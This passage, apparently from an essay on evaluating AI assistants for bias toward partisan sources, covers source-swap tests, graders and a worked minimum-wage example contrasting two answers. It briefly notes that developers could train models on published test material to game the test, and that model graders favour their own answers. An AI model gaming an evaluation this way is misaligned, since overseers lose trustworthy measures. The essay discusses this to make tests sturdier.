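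The graders check whether each answer attributes the estimate, mentions the funding, uses a neutral verb such as "estimates" rather than "claims", and keeps the words "could" and "up to". The table shows what they might find in 100 answers for each name.

| What the answer does | Larkfield (restaurants) | Marlow (unions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the estimate | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
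| Mentions the funding | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Uses a neutral verb, if it attributes the estimate | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Keeps the uncertainty | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

All four gaps make the estimate more convincing when it comes from the unions. Part of each gap could be due to chance, so testers should also compare batches of answers that used the same name, as the Princeton researchers did. If two batches of 100 answers about Larkfield typically differ by 6 points on funding, the 40-point gap is 34 points wider than chance alone would usually produce.

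Testers should publish the percentages as well as the gap, because an assistant that mentioned the funding in 5% of answers for both groups would have no gap but would tell almost nobody who paid. They should also repeat the test on other topics and average the size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. Otherwise a 40-point gap against employers on wages and a 40-point gap against environmental groups on energy would average to zero.

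An assistant could also raise its score by attributing every claim, so each copy should include some undisputed facts. An answer that attributes those facts should lose a point.

Testers can also vary where the funding statement appears. They can put it on the page in some copies, on a separate "About" page in others, and omit it from the rest. An assistant shouldn't lose points for leaving out information it couldn't have found.

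Testers need a separate test for how firmly an answer presents the finding, because a finding that goes against a group's interest deserves more confidence. They can write a second version of the report with the same method but few job losses, and put each version under each group's name. Graders then rate each answer's firmness from 0 to 10.

| Publisher | Heavy job losses | Few job losses |
|---|---|---|
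| Larkfield (restaurants) | 4 | 7 |
| Marlow (unions) | 7 | 6 |

This assistant is right to have less confidence in findings that suit the group that published them. But it lowers its confidence by 3 points for the restaurants' findings and only 1 point for the unions' findings, although both used the same method.

Tests with invented groups show how an assistant reacts to a funding statement, but not how it treats a group whose reputation it already knows. To test that, testers can pair real reports that come from opposing groups but use similar data and methods, and give both to the assistant at once. The reports will never match perfectly, but testers can see whether the assistant labels one source and leaves the other looking independent in the same answer.

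Testers shouldn't put invented reports on the open web, because assistants might cite them to real users. They can instead upload the reports to the assistant or supply them through a private search tool. Neither method tests which pages the assistant would find by itself, so testers also need live audits like the one in which Miyazaki and Thompson traced what models searched for, found and cited. Repeating both kinds of test often would help. Abazorius (2026) reports in *Q&A* that MIT researchers ran a dashboard during the midterms that followed chatbots' answers in real time.

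Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun its test. But developers can also train their models on this material. A source-swap test would be harder to game if testers published the method and some sample documents but kept the other documents private.

### Who should grade

Models can do much of the grading cheaply, especially for simple facts such as whether an answer mentions restaurant chains. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85%. But two models can agree and both be wrong, for example if they learned from the same web pages that a certain union-funded group is "nonpartisan".

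Models can also apply the same grading instructions differently. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini graded leniently and GPT-4.1 strictly, and that both slightly favored their own answers when grading against their developers' rules.

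Groseclose and Milyo hired research assistants so that Al Gore's supporters and George W. Bush's supporters each coded about half the data. A similar approach would suit judgements about loaded words, with graders from both parties reading answers that have the groups' names removed. Graders would often still guess the side from a label like "restaurant-funded", so testers could show some of them the same sentence with "union-funded" instead.

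A developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own assistant. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with three outside groups on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. This is a good step, but two of the groups, the Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation, are think tanks. They have a stake in how assistants describe think tanks, so they shouldn't be the only ones grading those descriptions.

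### Equal treatment and unequal evidence

Anthropic's measure of even-handedness gives higher scores when the evidence on both sides is similarly strong. That makes sense when users ask for persuasive essays, because each user wants the best case for one position. It would be a bad target for an answer about what a policy does. If one side has ten good studies and the other has two weak ones, an assistant can make the two sides look equal only by leaving out good evidence or exaggerating the weak evidence.

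Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that other studies found that models focused on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side. Groseclose and Milyo say that their definition of bias has nothing to do with accuracy. Nyhan replies that the political centre "has no monopoly on truth". Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true neutrality impossible and recommends practical approximations.

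One workable approximation is to require equal treatment only where the quality of the evidence doesn't matter. Whether a report is strong or weak, an assistant should attribute its disputed claims, say who funded it, use neutral verbs and summarize it accurately. The confidence and space it gives each report should depend on the evidence.

Testers can check whether an assistant treats partisan sources fairly by using real reports, if reviewers first rate each report's quality. The reviewers should see the method but not the publisher or the result, since a welcome result can make a study look better than it is. Suppose the reports come in pairs, one published by employers and one by unions. The reviewers rate one report in each pair 8 out of 10 and the other 4, and each side has the better report in half the pairs. If the assistant presents the better report 3 points more firmly whichever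 side published it, it is being fair. If the difference is 5 points when the unions have the better report but only 1 when the employers do, the assistant favours the unions, even though it presents the better report more firmly every time.

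## What would a well-sourced answer on the minimum wage look like?

Suppose a user asks, "Should the US raise the federal minimum wage?" This debate involves real think tanks, unlike the fictional Larkfield Institute. Some have ties to employers and others to unions, and two share the initials EPI. The assistant has to find out what the evidence shows and who produced it, then explain both briefly.

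### The proposals and the estimates

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. According to *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed* (Hooson, 2026), a House bill, the Living Wage for All Act, would raise it to $25 by 2031 for large employers and by 2038 for others. *Democrats' Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable* (O'Neil, 2026) gives the deadlines as 2032 and 2039, so an assistant should check the bill itself before mentioning them. The bill hasn't had a committee hearing and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

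The latest official estimate concerns an older bill, which would have raised the minimum to $17 by July 2029. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, ran 1,000 simulations that varied how fast wages would grow without the bill and how strongly employers would react to it. In *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), CBO reports an average loss of 700,000 jobs and a median loss of 500,000. It estimated a one-third chance that the loss would be between zero and 500,000 jobs, and a one-third chance that it would be between 500,000 and 1.4 million. In the remaining third of cases, either more than 1.4 million jobs would be lost or employment would rise. An answer needs both ends of the range, because a supporter could accurately quote the bottom and an opponent the top.

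CBO also expected 400,000 fewer people in poverty, which is coincidentally the same number as Larkfield's invented job losses. The report gives no range for this figure. CBO's interactive tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, plots one on a chart, but an assistant that reads only the page's text would miss it. The tool only goes up to $17, so it can't be used for the $25 bill. The 2023 estimate is also getting old, since it assumed a first increase in July 2024 that never happened.

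The two institutes called EPI have also published estimates, but often of other proposals. The Economic Policy Institute's *Myths vs. facts about the minimum wage* (Martinez Hickey, 2026) repeats a poverty estimate for a 2021 bill with a $15 minimum, and its *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* (Zipperer, 2026) argues for about $20 in 2030. The Employment Policies Institute's figures appear in O'Neil's article and in Ocean State Current's *Democrat Socialists' $17 Minimum Wage Proposal Could Cost Up to 1.7M Jobs*. *$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs* (Mashayekhi, 2021) reports CBO's figures for the 2021 bill.

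| Proposal | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $15 by 2025 | CBO | 1.4 million jobs lost; 900,000 people out of poverty |
| $15 by 2025 | Economic Policy Institute | 1.8 to 3.7 million people out of poverty |
| $17 by 2029 | CBO | 700,000 jobs lost; 400,000 people out of poverty |
| $17 | Employment Policies Institute | Up to 1.7 million jobs lost |
| $20 by 2030 | Economic Policy Institute | Raises for 39.6 million workers; little or no job loss |
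| $25 | Employment Policies Institute | 5 million jobs lost |

An assistant that compared 3.7 million people out of poverty with CBO's 400,000 would be using estimates for different bills. The Employment Policies Institute's estimate of 1.7 million also needs care. The institute said that its economists had used CBO's methods, but CBO's own estimate, published later with updated methods, was less than half as high. A reader could easily mistake "using CBO methods" for CBO's endorsement, though the difference doesn't show bad faith.

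### Which EPI?

The Economic Policy Institute's *Describing EPI* calls the institute "an independent, nonprofit think tank" and credits its work with helping to win minimum-wage increases. In 2024, foundations supplied 78% of its funding and labour unions 12%, down from 27% in the early 2010s. Annenberg Classroom's undated page *Economic Policy Institute* says that the board includes several union presidents but still gives the unions' share of funding as about 30%, so an assistant that relied on it would report more than double the current share. The institute publishes a yearly list of donors who give $500 or more, though donors can ask for anonymity.

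"Union-funded" would therefore be an exaggeration, but the union link is still relevant. Unions have campaigned for historically high minimum wages over the past decade, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute suggests in a co-written paper that they do so partly for the good publicity.

The Employment Policies Institute also describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation that sponsors "nonpartisan research", according to On Think Tanks' *Employment Policies Institute*. Karbal (2026), in *Nonprofit opposing $15/hour minimum wage in Pa. linked to combative PR firm*, reports that the institute shares an office suite with Berman and Company, a public relations firm, and that one of the firm's partners is the institute's president. In 2024 the institute paid the firm nearly $652,000, which was 94% of the institute's revenue and 80% of its spending. (Karbal puts the share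 of spending at 85%, but the amounts in the article work out at 80%.) The tax filings in ProPublica's *Employment Policies Institute Foundation* show no staff salaries that year beyond $3,000 for directors. The institute's spokesperson told Karbal that an independent board leads it and that hundreds of nonprofits have similar arrangements.

The link to restaurants is harder to prove, because the institute doesn't name its donors and the firm doesn't name its clients. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, an advocacy group, says the firm has represented restaurant chains and food companies. The firm's website quotes a television report calling the firm the food and beverage industry's "weapon of mass destruction". But InfluenceWatch's *The Employment Policies Institute (EPI)*, a page from a conservative watchdog, lists donors traced through tax filings, including conservative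 foundations such as the Searle Freedom Trust, which gave $300,000 in 2019, about a sixth of the institute's revenue. The evidence therefore supports describing the institute as "managed by a PR firm with restaurant-industry ties", but not as "restaurant-funded".

The Employment Policies Institute and the Economic Policy Institute are easily confused because both go by "EPI". In Pennsylvania's debate over a $15 minimum, Commonwealth Foundation's *Minimum Wage 2026* opposes the increase and cites "EPI", meaning the Employment Policies Institute, for a loss of up to 85,779 jobs. Keystone Research Center's *Testimony For the Pennsylvania House Democratic Policy Committee Hearing* supports an increase with data from the Economic Policy Institute. The Washington Stand wrote about a survey by "EPI", which it had first called the "Employment Policy Institute", neither group's name. Annenberg Classroom's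 *Employment Policies Institute* warns readers about the similar names, then makes the same mistake in the next paragraph. An assistant that retrieves a passage from the middle of a page may see only the initials, and has to find out which group they stand for before it uses the claim.

### What the research shows

Each institute says the research supports its position. Martinez Hickey writes that 90% of high-quality studies find no meaningful rise in unemployment. The Employment Policies Institute, quoted by O'Neil, says most research over three decades finds that minimum wage increases reduce employment.

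Two academic reviews seem to disagree in much the same way. In *Myth or Measurement* (2022), David Neumark and Peter Shirley found that about 79% of the estimates in American studies were negative, meaning that employment fell. In *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024), Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer, who works at the Economic Policy Institute, found that the typical effect was small. They measured

own-wage elasticity = % change in employment / % change in affected workers' average wage

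and got a median of −0.13. If affected workers' average wage rises by 10%, employment among them falls by 1.3%. Neumark and Shirley would count that result as negative, and Dube and Zipperer would count it as small, so both reviews can be right about the same study.

They disagree, though, about the size of the effect, which matters a great deal to a forecast. CBO's 2021 report used an elasticity of −0.48. An economist quoted by Common Dreams (2021) objected that CBO had given too much weight to studies with large losses, and estimated that the $15 bill would eliminate fewer than 500,000 jobs, not 1.4 million. The argument has continued this year. *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), in the conservative Manhattan Institute's City Journal, discusses two new studies in which Dube and colleagues found little or no effect. A working paper by Neumark and Emma Wohl found that higher minimums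 reduced low-income workers' hours, employment and income, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds*.

Few studies cover minimums as high as the new proposals. Zipperer acknowledges that most American evidence comes from minimums well below two-thirds of the median wage, the level he recommends. He points to California, which raised its minimum for fast-food chains from $16 to $20 in 2024, and says research finds little or no job loss there. *The 'Living Wage' Attack on Jobs and Prosperity* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites economists who estimate the loss at 18,000 jobs.

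Even CBO's elasticity of −0.48 implies that low-paid workers gain as a group. If their average wage rises by 10% and their employment falls by 4.8%, their total pay rises by about 4.7%. But workers who lose their jobs don't receive the others' raises, and no estimate of the elasticity can show whether that tradeoff is fair.

### Deciding how to treat each claim

The user's question has factual, predictive and value parts, and the assistant can sort the main claims before it starts writing.

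| Claim | Kind | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009 | Fact | State plainly |
| Studies disagree about job losses | Fact | State plainly |
| A $17 minimum would cost 700,000 jobs | Prediction | Attribute to CBO, with the year and range |
| A $25 minimum would cost 5 million jobs | Prediction | Attribute and label |
| A $20 minimum in 2030 would cost few or no jobs | Prediction | Attribute and label |
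| Raises for many workers justify some lost jobs | Value | Present as a choice, and name people on each side |

CBO's figure needs attribution because it is a forecast that other economists dispute. CBO doesn't need a label about its interests, since it has no declared side and both sides rely on its numbers. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott (2023), a Democratic sponsor of the $17 bill, said CBO's report showed benefits that "far outweigh the potential costs". American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepted the same numbers in *The Daily Dish* but said the bill "flunks as an anti-poverty program" because it would lift "only" 400,000 people out of poverty.

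The fairest labels for the two institutes give the same sort of fact about each: its link to a group that gains or loses when wages rise. One gets some of its funding from unions, and a PR firm with restaurant-industry ties manages the other. "Liberal" and "conservative" would be shorter but would hide those links. A broad category can be even worse. A reader who saw only "a business group" might guess the wrong side for Business for a Fair Minimum Wage, whose chief executive argues in *Business and Minimum Wage Research Summary* (Sklar, 2026) that increases don't reduce employment.

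A political label suits Scott and the American Action Forum better, because the answer would quote their judgement of the bill rather than a forecast.

### A poor answer and a better one

Every number in this answer comes from a real source:

> According to the Economic Policy Institute, the federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009. Supporters of an increase say it would reduce poverty. EPI found that it would lift 3.7 million people out of poverty, and 90% of high-quality studies show no meaningful job losses. Critics warn that it would hurt the workers it is meant to help. EPI, a nonprofit research organization, found that the $25 proposal would cost 5 million jobs. Even the Congressional Budget Office admits that an increase would eliminate 700,000 jobs and lift only 400,000 people out of poverty. Research also shows that California's $20 minimum for fast-food workers cost 18,000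 jobs, although a union-backed think tank claims that it had little effect. There are strong arguments on both sides, and whether the US should raise the minimum wage depends on your priorities.

A better answer of about the same length:

> Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how high it would go and how you weigh raises for many workers against lost jobs for some. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In 2023, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising it to $17 by 2029 would eliminate about 700,000 jobs (probably between zero and 1.4 million) and lift 400,000 people out of poverty. Representative Bobby Scott, a Democratic sponsor, said the benefits far outweighed the costs. The center-right American Action Forum said the plan failed as an anti-poverty program. A newer bill would raise the minimum to $25. The Employment Policies Institute, run by a PR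 firm with restaurant-industry ties, estimates that this would eliminate 5 million jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, partly funded by unions, expects little or no job loss from a $20 minimum in 2030. Studies disagree about job losses, and few have tested minimums this high.

The better answer opens with what the decision depends on, while the poor one leaves this to its last sentence and describes it only as "your priorities". The better answer also gives the current minimum wage without a source, because nobody disputes the figure.

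The revised answer gives both institutes' full names. The poor answer called both "EPI", so a single institute seemed to promise less poverty and then predict 5 million lost jobs. The revised answer also omits the description "a nonprofit research organization", which is true of both institutes and doesn't help the reader identify either one's interest.

The better answer leaves out two of the Economic Policy Institute's figures. The 3.7 million was the top of a range for the $15 bill, so it didn't belong beside estimates for $17 and $25. The 90% was one side's summary of the research, which the poor answer stated as fact, and "studies disagree" is a less striking but more accurate description.

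The revised answer now gives a year, a wage level and a range for CBO's estimate. It drops "even", "admits" and "only", which made CBO sound reluctant to report a routine forecast. It also replaces the anonymous "supporters" and "critics" with named speakers, attributing the complaint that 400,000 is too few to the American Action Forum and putting Scott's opposite judgement next to it.

The poor answer treats the two sides of the California dispute unequally. It presents one study's findings as what "research shows", but calls the study's opponents "union-backed" and reports what they "claim". A fair account would need several more sentences, so the better answer replaces the California dispute with a warning that few studies have tested minimums this high. That warning is more useful than "there are strong arguments on both sides", which would fit almost any question.

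The answer includes the 5 million figure because the bill now before Congress would raise the minimum wage to $25, and CBO doesn't seem to have published an estimate for that level. One could reasonably object to including the figure, since it comes from a group with a stake in the issue.

### When the user asks for something else

Whatever the request, the assistant should keep the two institutes distinct and shouldn't present an advocate's forecast as fact. The request mostly affects how much of the other side the assistant includes.

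Someone preparing for a debate may ask for the best argument for a $25 minimum wage. The assistant should argue that case well, without a rebuttal after every point. It can cite Zipperer's figures that the federal minimum is at its lowest real value in 77 years and that 14 million workers earn less than $15 an hour. It can also use his argument that low-paid workers may earn more over a year even if some of them spend longer between jobs. It should still name his institute and mention its union funding, if only because the user's opponent may bring them up. It can close by warning that CBO expected job losses even at $17.

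A user who asks for the case against raising the minimum wage should get an equally well-sourced answer. CBO expected younger and less educated people to suffer a disproportionate share of the job losses, and half of those left without jobs in 2029 to have stopped looking for work. The libertarian Cato Institute calculates that the bill for a $25 minimum wage would raise the minimum to as high as 95% of the median wage in the metropolitan areas it affects most.

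**The user pastes in one report to summarise.** Here the job is to describe what the report says, so the assistant shouldn't add the other side's evidence throughout. But it should keep attributing the claims, and keep anything it adds separate from the summary. For the Employment Policies Institute's study of the $25 bill, it could write:

> The Employment Policies Institute estimates that a $25 federal minimum wage would eliminate 5 million jobs, 1.7 million of them in restaurants and bars. More than half of the losses would fall on workers under 25. The institute based its model on research by the Congressional Budget Office and other economists. A PR firm with restaurant-industry ties manages the institute, and the Congressional Budget Office didn't make this estimate; neither of these two facts comes from the institute's report.

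If the pasted text says only "EPI" and nothing in it shows which one, the assistant should ask.

**The user wants one sentence.** There is no room for two institutes and their labels, and the assistant should drop the partisan figures before it drops the labels:

> Raising the federal minimum wage would increase pay for millions of workers, but others could lose their jobs, and economists disagree about how many.

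If the user wants a number, the assistant can give CBO's estimate for a $17 minimum wage, with its range, in one sentence. The shorter answer "EPI says it would cost 5 million jobs" is the worst choice available.

**The user asks which side is right.** The assistant can judge the factual part and explain why it won't judge the rest:

> Each side is partly right about jobs. Most studies find that past increases led to some job loss, though it was often small. There is little evidence about a national minimum as high as $25, so I'd doubt confident forecasts in either direction. Whether higher pay for many people justifies lost jobs for some is a question of values, and I'd rather help you think it through than choose for you.

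This answer needs no labels because it uses no figures from partisan sources. It gives the assistant's own reading of the research, so it should link to reviews from both camps. Replying only that "both sides make good points" would avoid the part of the question that evidence can help answer.

### The cost in length and readability

Labels take up 20 of the 150 words in the better answer. They leave no room for the effect on prices, the separate minimum for tipped workers or the differences in living costs between states, any of which might matter more to a particular user than who manages a think tank. The clauses about funding also separate each institute's name from its estimate, which makes both sentences harder to follow, especially for someone listening to the answer.

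Leaving out the two sentences about the institutes would cut the answer to 106 words and remove its most awkward phrasing. The answer would still include CBO's estimate for $17, but no forecast for anything higher. The shorter version may be better for a quick question on a phone.

The labels also leave out detail. A reader can't tell from "restaurant-industry ties" that the evidence comes partly from an advocacy group, or that the institute's known donors include conservative foundations. "Some of its funding" could mean 12% or 40%. The assistant can put these details behind a link or save them for a follow-up question, but most users will never see them.

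Checking the two institutes properly required tax filings, a funding page and a reporter's investigation. A developer that saved the results would have to keep them up to date. For example, a label written in the early 2010s would still list the unions' share of the Economic Policy Institute's funding as 27%.
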